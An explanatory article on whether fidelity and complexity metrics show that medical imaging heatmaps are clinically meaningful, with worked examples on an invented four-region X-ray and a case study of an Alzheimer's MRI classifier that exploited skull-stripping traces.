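# Do fidelity and complexity metrics show whether medical imaging heatmaps are clinically meaningful?

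## What a saliency map is and what it can be judged on

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In a three-dimensional scan, such as an MRI, the map scores voxels, the small cubes that make up the volume. Radiology software usually shows the map as a coloured layer over the scan, with warm colours for high scores. If a model gives a mammogram a high probability of cancer, the map should show which parts of the mammogram led to that probability.

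Researchers who develop or compare saliency maps often grade them with automatic metrics. A fidelity score estimates how well a map reflects what the model used, and a complexity score measures how widely the map spreads its importance. A heatmap can score well on both even if its bright region does not mark the disease. The fidelity score may be a poor measure of fidelity, or it may be a good measure of fidelity to a model that relies on the wrong evidence. The complexity score does not depend on location at all, so a map with one bright spot gets the same score wherever the spot lies.

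### From scan to score

Much of the work on saliency maps concerns convolutional neural networks, which process an image through a stack of layers. Software first resizes the scan and standardises its pixel values (*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, 2026, a review for radiologists). As Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, each layer then slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The layer then sets negative values to zero and often shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Filters in early layers respond to edges and corners, while those in late layers respond to larger structures, such as a dog's face in a photograph. The final layers combine the resulting feature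 maps into one score per class ("pneumonia", "no pneumonia") and convert the scores into probabilities.

During training, an algorithm sets the network's filter values. It compares the network's output with the correct label for many example scans and adjusts the values a little each time to reduce the error. The label usually applies to the whole scan and does not show where the evidence is. The network can therefore reduce its error by using any feature that distinguishes scans with different labels, including a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not evidence of the disease. A saliency map is one way to look for such shortcuts.

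### How attribution methods produce a map

An attribution method produces a saliency map from a trained network and an image. Methods define importance differently, so two of them can give quite different maps for the same network and scan.

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score, then took the absolute value. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels. These maps tend to look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps.

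A gradient only describes small changes, which causes a different problem. Once a finding is strong enough to push the output to its maximum, a slightly stronger finding makes no difference, so the gradient is zero even though the finding produced the output. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, gets around this by starting from a neutral baseline image x′, often an all-black one, and moving in a straight line to the actual image x. For each pixel i:

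attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i along the path)

In Integrated Gradients, the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. Suppose a model has a single input, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2, the plain gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies the change in input, 2, by the average gradient, ½, which gives 1, the whole change in output. Because of this multiplication, a pixel that is black in the scan always gets zero when the baseline is black, and air is close to black on an ordinary chest X-ray. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for a photograph of a black ball.

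Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computed a heatmap from the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. They weighted each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, added the weighted maps together and kept only the positive values. The heatmap is coarse because the last layer in their networks is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the full image, so a small lesion can fit inside one cell. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes at least eight variants of Grad-CAM, some of which replace the gradient with the change in score after masking or removing part of the input.

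Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the input pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) pass the score backwards one layer at a time and keep the total constant. In their basic example, each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, they receive 2, 1.5 and −0.5. Negative relevance counts as evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that more than one algorithm can satisfy, and they note that keeping the total constant does not guarantee a meaningful map. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes different sharing rules for different layers. Two studies that report "LRP" may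 therefore have used different procedures.

Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position; the largest drops show where the image mattered most. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference when they checked the fidelity of Grad-CAM, so it is both an attribution method and a standard for judging other methods. A weakness in both uses is that a scan with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data.

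With any saliency method, someone has to turn the numbers into colours. Smilkov and colleagues had to cap the few most extreme values because a map can otherwise come out almost entirely black. Display choices like this account for some of what a viewer notices in a heatmap.

### Five properties, one X-ray

People use "a good heatmap" to mean at least five different things, and one invented case shows how they differ. A patient has a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors have already put in a drain to let the air out, and monitoring leads cross the chest. The patient was lying down for a portable X-ray, so the air has collected towards the front and base of the chest. The radiologist wrongly assumes the patient was upright and expects the air at the top. The classifier gives a high probability of pneumothorax, but only because of the drain and the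 leads. Relying on the drain is realistic, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists chest drains among the known shortcuts of pneumothorax models.

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well a map reflects what the model used. In this example, a map that follows the drain and every lead to the edges of the film has high fidelity. But it covers a lot of the image, matches nothing the radiologist would mark and highlights no evidence of trapped air.

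Complexity is how widely a map spreads importance across the image. Low complexity alone doesn't make a map useful, since a map that highlights only a single dot on the patient's shoulder has very low complexity. Simple maps are still desirable because, as Selvaraju and colleagues remark, a fully faithful explanation would describe the entire model, which nobody could read. A usable map therefore has to leave things out. How much it should leave out depends on the disease, since some diseases spread over a large part of an organ.

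Plausibility is how closely a map matches what an expert would mark or expect. Broad shading over the tops of both lungs would satisfy this radiologist, even though the model did not use that region and there is no air in it.

A heatmap is clinically relevant if the regions it highlights carry evidence that matters for the medical question, which has to be established from anatomy, pathology or clinicians' judgment. Clinical relevance differs from plausibility when an expert's expectation is wrong for the scan at hand. Faint patches along the diaphragm, the base of the lung and the edge of the heart would be clinically relevant because the air has changed the image there. This radiologist would probably still dismiss them, and the classifier did not use them.

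A map is useful if a person does a task better with it than without it. For diagnosis, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends asking doctors to diagnose with the system's help and comparing them with a reasonable baseline. A map can be useful even if it has none of the other four properties. Suppose the software prints random speckle over every film from a portable machine, and the classifier happens to do badly on those films. A doctor who has learned to distrust speckled films rereads this film slowly and finds the air. Usefulness also depends on the task. The map of the drain and leads doesn't help with the diagnosis, but it would be very useful to an engineer checking the model for shortcuts.

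Real maps usually have several of these properties to some degree, so it is easy to check one and assume the rest. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) help show where that assumption enters by dividing an explanation into evidence, which comes from the model, and an interpretation, which people add. In their terms, the numbers in a heatmap are evidence, and "the disease is here" is an interpretation.

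### Why a convincing map is not a faithful one

The standard distinction between fidelity and plausibility comes from research on language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They think it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that seems sensible but is unrelated to how the model reached the prediction. The radiology equivalent is a heatmap that highlights the lesion when the model relied on something else. A radiologist can't detect this by inspecting the map, because a faithful map of a sound model would look the same.

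Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure fidelity, because raters do not know how the model reached its answer and would not need an explanation if they did. They reject labels supplied by people for a similar reason. A radiologist's outline of a tumour shows the area the model should have used, but when the model is wrong, a faithful map may have to highlight a different area. Overlap with the outline therefore measures plausibility, or clinical relevance if the outline is accurate. For a very accurate model, the outline may be a reasonable guess at what the model used, but only if there is evidence, other than high accuracy on data that contain shortcuts, that the model does not rely on those shortcuts.

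They rule out user performance as well, with an imaginary text heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, since they would learn to trust the nicer-looking maps, yet every highlighted word is arbitrary. (The speckled X-ray is a variant of this.)

Jacovi and Goldberg treat fidelity as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Answering this requires some kind of measurement, which is difficult.

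### Why researchers use proxy scores

A trained network contains no record of why it reached a decision, so there is no correct answer to check a saliency map against. Anyone can inspect the network's filter values, but these do not list the regions that decided a case. Smilkov and colleagues faced this problem with their noisy gradient maps. They had no way to know in advance whether the scattered pixels were central to the network's decision or a by-product of the method.

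One way to test a saliency map is to alter the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the class score falls. A fall may mean that those pixels were important, or that the altered image was too unusual for the network to handle. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated the side effects of altering the image from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They therefore set down axioms that any attribution method should satisfy. For example, if an image and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Such axioms can rule methods out, but a method that satisfies them still depends on choices such as the baseline, and the axioms don't establish whether a given map helps with a given scan.

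The other option is to test maps on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), note that even general experiments with human subjects take time, money and formal approval, and a study of diagnosis also needs doctors. A computer can score thousands of maps without human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally grounded evaluation, which uses a formal definition as a proxy for the quality researchers care about.

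They consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being studied, though they also accept proxies for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They regard choosing the proxy as the hard part. The rest is optimisation, and researchers can raise a score for years without checking that it correlates with anything a doctor needs. Fidelity and complexity scores are proxies of this sort. Researchers usually measure fidelity by altering the highlighted regions and recording the model's output, and they calculate complexity from the map's numbers alone, so they can compute both scores without knowing where in the scan the disease is.

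## How fidelity and complexity scores are calculated

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for an image x, φᵢ is the importance the heatmap gives to pixel i, and d is the number of pixels.

### A scan with four regions

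In an invented example, a chest X-ray has four regions of equal size: a hospital marker (a tag that shows where the film was taken), a lesion, the rest of the lung, and the background. Each region adds a fixed amount to the model's disease score: 0.7 for the marker, 0.2 for the lesion, 0.1 for the rest of the lung, and 0 for the background. The full image therefore scores 1. The model uses the marker as a shortcut, perhaps because one hospital treats most of the sick patients in the dataset.

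Map A gives the four regions exactly these weights, so it describes the model perfectly. Map B gives 0.7 to the lesion, 0.2 to the other lung, 0.1 to the marker and 0 to the background, which is what a radiologist would hope to see. Dembinsky and colleagues warn about cases like map B, where a flawed model and an unfaithful map together look like success.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels in order of the importance the heatmap assigns them, highest first, and records the model's probability for the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities plotted against the share of pixels removed. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the model used, the curve drops early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from an image with little or no content and puts the pixels back in the same order, so a good heatmap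 produces an early rise and a large area.

With n equal steps and model scores s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the trapezoid rule gives:

area = (s₀/2 + s₁ + … + sₙ₋₁ + sₙ/2) / n

Deleting the four regions in map A's order takes the score from 1 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.225. Deleting them in map B's order, which starts with the lesion, takes the score from 1 to 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.5. In the insertion test, map A's order produces scores of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.775. Map B's order produces 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.5. Map A does better on both tests because its deletion area is smaller and its insertion area is larger.

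Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE* (2018). Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they reject human annotation as a test of fidelity, because a box drawn around a car would count against a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on the road. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) traces the approach to Samek and colleagues, who in 2016 measured the area over the curve rather than under it, so higher scores are better in their version.

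Removed pixels have to be replaced with other values. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a plain background the outline of the inserted region can affect the classification. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. The choice of replacement can change which attribution method scores best, as happens with breast MRI.

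The shape of a map also affects its scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply peaked maps tend to do better on deletion, because the output falls fastest when the first few patches removed contain the most important evidence. Spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion, which starts from an empty image, so secondary evidence helps. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its early images stay close to the original. A method that wins only one of the two tests may therefore do so because of how sharp its maps are.

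### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order in which a map ranks the regions. A map with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in map A's order would get the same areas as map A, although it understates the marker's importance and gives weight to a background that the model ignores. Two other scores account for the size of the weights.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a number of pixels and draw many random subsets S of that size. For each subset they replace the pixels with a baseline value, record how far the model's output drops, and add up the importance that the map gave to those pixels. The score is the correlation between the two quantities:

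faithfulness correlation = corr over S of (Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Map A gets 1 because its weights match every drop. Map B gets −0.07 because its weights are almost unrelated to the drops. An image has too many subsets to test them all, so the user tests a sample, which Bhatt and colleagues warn may give an inaccurate estimate. The user also has to choose the baseline, which could be an image for which the model's output is close to zero, the average of the training images, or content filled in by a generative model.

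Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced an earlier correlation of this kind with a squared error:

infidelity = average over I of (Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

I is the change that the tester subtracts from the image. The sum Σ Iᵢφᵢ is the drop in output that the map predicts for that change, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. A perfect map has an infidelity of 0, so lower is better. Suppose each region in the example counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the tester removes one region at a time. Map A predicts every drop correctly, so its infidelity is 0. Map B is wrong by 0.6 for the marker, 0.5 for the lesion, 0.1 for the other lung and 0 for the background. Its infidelity is the average of the squares of these errors, which is 0.155.

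Unlike a correlation, infidelity depends on the scale of the map's values. Multiplying every value in map A by three leaves the correlation at 1 but raises the infidelity from 0 to 0.54, which is worse than map B's. The heatmap still looks the same if the software fits the colours to the map's own range. Two papers could therefore report different "fidelity" scores for the same heatmaps because one of them rescaled the maps.

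The choice of I matters even more, and Yeh and colleagues derive the optimal map for several choices. If the tester changes one pixel at a time, the optimal map is the plain gradient for tiny changes and a map based on single-pixel occlusion for complete removal. If the tester replaces the whole image with a baseline at once, any map with the right total is optimal, including those from Integrated Gradients and LRP. This last test is very weak, because maps A and B both add up to 1 and would both get a perfect 0, even though map B puts most of its importance in the wrong place. A low infidelity therefore means little unless the paper reports which changes the tester made. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours are still there.

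### Removing pixels and retraining

With all of these scores, as with occlusion, the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they retrained networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, so much of the original fall probably occurred because the damaged images were unlike the training data.

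Hooker and colleagues' alternative is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The tester computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The tester then plots the new network's accuracy on the altered test set against the share of pixels removed. A sharper drop in accuracy is better because it suggests that the map found pixels that carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each attribution method and level of removal, and they included a random ranking and an edge detector as controls that ignore the model.

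The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and a ranking that put those four last. Removing the useless inputs without retraining the model still reduced accuracy quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked reasonable. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone. On photographs, maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. A variant that squares the maps before averaging, and another that takes their variance, did much better than random.

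Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different network from the one that produced the maps. This difference matters a great deal when a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the marker and the lesion in the four-region scan each predict the label well on their own. Map A correctly ranks the marker first, but once the marker is removed from every training image, a new network can learn to use the lesion and lose no accuracy. At that level of removal, map A's score doesn't reflect its correct ranking. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels for this reason. When half of the image is removed in map A's order, both the marker and the lesion are gone, and accuracy should fall. In map B's order, both are gone only when three quarters of the image is removed.

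Remove-and-retrain is therefore better suited to finding pixels that carry information about the label than to finding the pixels that a particular model used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the method has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

Scores calculated without changing the model can also rank two maps in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this for infidelity and two scores that other researchers defined for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the highlighted parts are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted parts remain, and lower is better.

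Redundant findings alone can make comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank two heatmaps in opposite orders. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its score if it finds at least one lung nodule and 0.4 if it finds fluid, and a scan shows two nodules and some fluid. One map highlights a single nodule and another highlights the fluid. Removing the highlighted nodule leaves the score unchanged because the other nodule is still there, while removing the fluid lowers it by 0.4, so the fluid map has better comprehensiveness. Keeping only the highlighted nodule gives a score of 0.6, while keeping only the fluid gives 0.4, so the nodule map has better sufficiency. Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of fidelity doesn't settle which score to use, and that evaluators have to justify their choice by what readers are supposed to learn from the explanation.

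### The parameter-randomisation check

A more basic question is whether a map depends on the trained model at all. An edge detector applied to a chest X-ray would trace the ribs and the border of the heart. Its output might look sensible, but it would be the same for any model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, describes a test of whether a map depends on what the network learned. The tester computes a map from the trained network, replaces learned weights with random ones, and computes the map again for the same image. The tester may randomise all the weights at once, randomise them cumulatively layer by layer, usually from the output towards the input, or randomise only one layer. The two maps may be compared using a rank correlation or a measure of visual similarity. Lower similarity is better, because a map that hardly changes cannot contain much of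 what the network learned.

The paper illustrates this with a model of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient map of this model is (w₁, w₂), so new weights always produce a new map. A companion test retrains the network on shuffled labels and again checks whether the map changes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found two methods insensitive to the model's weights and training data, even though they did well on other metrics. The methods were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

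That result may not hold for every dataset. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained different networks to recognise different objects in the same image. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient then passed. The paper concludes that the outcome depends on the data and the task, so a result from photographs may not apply to MRI scans.

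A method can pass the randomisation test and still highlight the wrong regions. For example, a method could compute map A correctly and then swap the values for the marker and the lesion. It would pass because its maps would still change whenever the weights did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore over-interprets a pass when it reports low similarity after randomisation and suggests that this makes the highlighted regions what the model sees.

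The randomisation check does not always agree with the other scores. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) compared attribution methods on two networks that predict the decade from a map of annual temperatures. Integrated Gradients and LRP did well on fidelity and complexity but worse on randomisation, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did the opposite. The check is also easy to confuse with robustness across training runs, where the tester compares heatmaps from properly trained copies of a model and more similarity is better.

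### Entropy, Gini index and effective complexity

The most common idea behind complexity scores is to measure how evenly a map spreads its importance. Bhatt and colleagues take the absolute value of each pixel's importance, divide it by the total to get the pixel's share, and calculate the entropy of the shares:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Lower entropy means a simpler map. Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It ranges from 0, when one feature has all the importance, to ln d, when all d features have the same importance (*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, 2026). Maps A and B both contain the shares 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so both have an entropy of 0.80 nats, out of a possible ln 4, or 1.39. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so evidence for the disease and evidence against it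 count alike.

An attribution method's resolution affects the entropy of its heatmaps, whatever the scan shows. Suppose only one cell of Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid is nonzero, and the software enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels by copying each cell's value. That cell then covers 256 pixels, and the entropy is ln 256, or about 5.5 nats. A gradient map can put all its attribution on one pixel, which gives an entropy of 0. The difference between the two scores would mostly reflect the difference in resolution.

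The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, works in the opposite direction: a higher value means a sparser map. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, sort the absolute values from smallest to largest, so that v₍₁₎ is the smallest and v₍d₎ the largest, and calculate:

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎ / Σv) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

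The formula gives 0 when all values are equal and 1 − 1/d when one pixel has the entire total. That maximum is 0.75 for four regions and almost 1 for an image, though Chalasani and colleagues state it as exactly 1. Maps A and B both score 0.55.

Chalasani and colleagues describe a sparse map as one in which only the features that are truly predictive of the output have significant importance. The Gini index measures only how few features receive the importance, not whether they are predictive. A map that concentrates all its importance on an irrelevant corner of the image therefore gets the best possible Gini index, even though it doesn't fit the description.

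Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define a complexity score that does use the model. For effective complexity, the tester keeps the k most important features at their actual values, lets all the others vary, and measures the expected error in the model's output. The score is the smallest k for which that error stays below a chosen tolerance:

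effective complexity = smallest k such that E[loss | top k features fixed] < ε

A lower effective complexity means a simpler heatmap. In a simplified version for the four-region scan, effective complexity is the smallest k for which the score drops by less than 0.35 when everything except the map's top k regions is blanked out. Map A's effective complexity is 1 because its top region, the marker, is enough to keep the score at 0.7. Map B's is 3 because its top region, the lesion, gives a score of only 0.2, adding the other lung raises it to 0.3, and the score recovers only when the marker is added third.

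Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also mention a simpler measure, the number of features with non-zero importance. Software can calculate this count, or a count of values above some threshold, without running the model. Such a count gives maps A and B the same score at any threshold. A paper that reports "effective complexity" therefore needs to state which calculation it used, because only the original definition is connected to fidelity.

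| Score | Better | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | lower | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Insertion area | higher | 0.775 | 0.5 |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 1 | −0.07 |
| Infidelity, removing one region at a time | lower | 0 | 0.155 |
| Effective complexity, simplified | lower | 1 | 3 |
| Entropy (nats) | lower | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gini index | higher | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Share of the map on the lesion | higher | 0.2 | 0.7 |

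The last row is relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total importance that falls inside a reference region, here the lesion. It is the only score in the table that uses the position of the disease, and the only one on which map B does better. The fidelity scores correctly rank map A higher because it better describes the model, which relies on the wrong evidence.

### Shuffling the pixels

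Entropy and the Gini index depend only on the set of values in a heatmap. The entropy formula adds up one term per pixel, so the order of the pixels does not matter. The Gini formula sorts the values first, which discards their positions. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a map that highlights a tumour would therefore not change either score, and neither would flipping the map left to right so that the bright patch lands on the healthy side.

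The four regions can take the values 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in 24 different arrangements, all with an entropy of 0.80. Six arrangements put the highest value on the lesion, six on the marker, six on the other lung and six on the background, so entropy can't be used to choose between them.

Complexity scores could still correlate with how well heatmaps locate lesions in a particular collection of scans. If a model tends to produce compact maps when it finds a lesion and scattered ones when it doesn't, the low-entropy maps in that collection will tend to highlight the right place. But this correlation would depend on the model and its data, and researchers would have to check it against anatomy or pathology.

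### When the disease is spread out

Complexity metrics can also favor a less accurate map. Suppose a disease affects all four regions equally and a sound model adds 0.25 to its score for each. The correct map gives every region a quarter of the importance. Its entropy is 1.39 nats and its Gini index is 0, the worst possible values for four regions. A map that puts all the importance on one region leaves out three quarters of the evidence but gets the best possible values, an entropy of 0 and a Gini index of 0.75.

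Deletion and insertion do not correct the error. Removing the regions in any order lowers the score from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so both maps have deletion and insertion areas of 0.5. A ranking that combined these areas with entropy would put the incomplete map first. Faithfulness correlation does not help either, because the correct map's values do not vary. Infidelity does distinguish the maps when the tester removes one region at a time, with a score of 0 for the correct map and about 0.19 for the incomplete one.

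In the first example, map B's deletion area of 0.5 indicated a bad map, but here no map can score lower. For a model that adds up non-negative contributions, the lowest possible deletion area is (1 − Gini)/2, where Gini is the Gini index of those contributions. This minimum is 0.225 for the model that relies on the marker and 0.5 for the one that detects diffuse disease. One model can therefore have a better average deletion area than another because its evidence is more concentrated, even if the maps are equally faithful, and a shortcut such as a small marker provides about the most concentrated evidence possible.

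### The case for complexity scores

Researchers still have good reasons to want simple maps. Bhatt and colleagues argue that people cannot process much information at once, so a map that uses every feature may be faithful but too difficult to understand. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez cite findings from cognitive science that people generally consider explanations good when they are simple and apply broadly. A radiologist with many scans to read doesn't have time to study faint speckle across a whole lung. If two maps are equally faithful to a model but one shows the evidence in a few clear patches, that one is probably better to display.

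Entropy is only a rough measure of how easy a heatmap is to read. Five hundred equally bright pixels have the same entropy whether they form one compact patch or are scattered over the scan, but a reader can take in the patch at a glance. Lowering entropy automatically can also make a map less faithful. Bhatt and colleagues combine several maps by moving each one towards their average, in steps, as long as the entropy falls. They do not rerun the model at any step, so a separate fidelity test would be needed to check whether the simpler map is less faithful than its sources.

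Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose using their metrics to choose a small set of explanations to show participants in human studies. They do not intend the metrics to replace those studies.

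## Alzheimer's scans: a classifier that used skull-stripping traces

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. Doctors look for this on MRI, particularly in the hippocampus, a small structure involved in memory, and in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that widen as the tissue around them shrinks. A clinician would hope to see these structures highlighted in an Alzheimer's classifier's heatmap. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, instead found most of the importance at the edge of the brain. They concluded that traces left by the software that prepared the scans had helped the classifier.

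### Eight versions of the same scans

The study, first released in January 2025, used 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls of similar age and sex. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used research database. All scans of one person were in the same set (training, validation or test), so a network could not do well on the test by recognising people from the training set.

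Skull stripping removes everything but the brain from a scan. Software estimates which voxels belong to the brain, called the brain mask, and turns everything outside the mask black. *Deep Learning Model for Prediction of Progressive Mild Cognitive Impairment* gives the usual reason for this step, that the skull acts as noise and makes classification worse. But stripping creates an edge where the mask ends. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, an earlier study from the same group, warned that a network might use this edge, and that stripping software can behave differently in different groups of patients. For example, if the software cut slightly deeper around shrunken brains, the edge would help the network predict the diagnosis.

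Tinauer and colleagues binarised the scans to test whether the networks needed the contrast between grey and white matter. They made every voxel brighter than a threshold white and every other voxel black, with the threshold set at 13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped scan is close to a solid silhouette of the brain. Higher thresholds show more of the internal anatomy, such as the ventricles.

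Doing this with and without skull stripping produced eight versions of the dataset. For each version, the researchers trained the same small network up to 30 times, using ten random splits of the data and three sets of starting values. They also tested the networks on scans from two Austrian studies, one of patients and one of controls. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 50.

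| Input to the network | ADNI, whole head | ADNI, stripped | Austria, whole head | Austria, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Binarised at 13.75% | 62.5 | 78.1 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Binarised at 27.5% | 72.7 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| Binarised at 41.25% | 78.0 | 81.6 | 69.5 | about 68 |

On ADNI, skull stripping raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, and binarising the stripped scans lowered it by 3.5 points at most. The researchers then mapped what the networks relied on, using a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. In the average map for the stripped scans, most of the relevance lay along the brain's boundary, and the maps from binarised scans looked similar. The ventricles began to appear at the 27.5% threshold and the hippocampus at 41.25%.

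Tinauer and colleagues inferred that the networks relied on the brain's volume and outline, which skull-stripping had made conspicuous, and hardly used texture. They call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues.

### What the accuracies establish

A network can classify about 80% of the binarised scans correctly, even though they have no contrast between grey and white matter. This finding doesn't depend on an attribution method, so no fault in LRP can undermine it.

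These accuracies are weaker evidence about the network trained on ordinary stripped scans because, as with remove-and-retrain, each comes from a new network trained only on the information that was left. They show that texture is unnecessary, but the original network may still have used it because it was available.

"Unchanged" is also slightly too strong. The researchers compared networks with McNemar tests, which count the scans that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't. After correction for multiple testing, between one and eight of up to 90 comparisons were significant for each binarised version of the stripped scans. But each test set had only about 300 scans, from perhaps 50 or 60 people, and no accuracy difference smaller than about 10 points reached significance, so the tests could easily have missed a real loss of three or four points.

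The bigger gap in the argument is that a silhouette still shows the brain's size and shape, both of which Alzheimer's disease changes. Tinauer and colleagues list brain volume among the markers that doctors use. A network that detected shrinkage from the outline would be measuring the disease, though crudely. To call the outline a shortcut, one has to show that it carries something else, such as traces left by the skull-stripping software.

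The best evidence that the classifier used skull-stripping traces comes from the Austrian scans described in the supplement by Tinauer and colleagues. Stripping raised performance by 10.5 points on ADNI but only 0.6 points on the Austrian scans, while the network trained on whole heads did about as well on both. A true sign of disease should have carried over better. The researchers also counted the voxels left in each scan. The whole-head counts were similar in the two datasets, but stripping introduced an offset between the datasets that differed between patients and controls.

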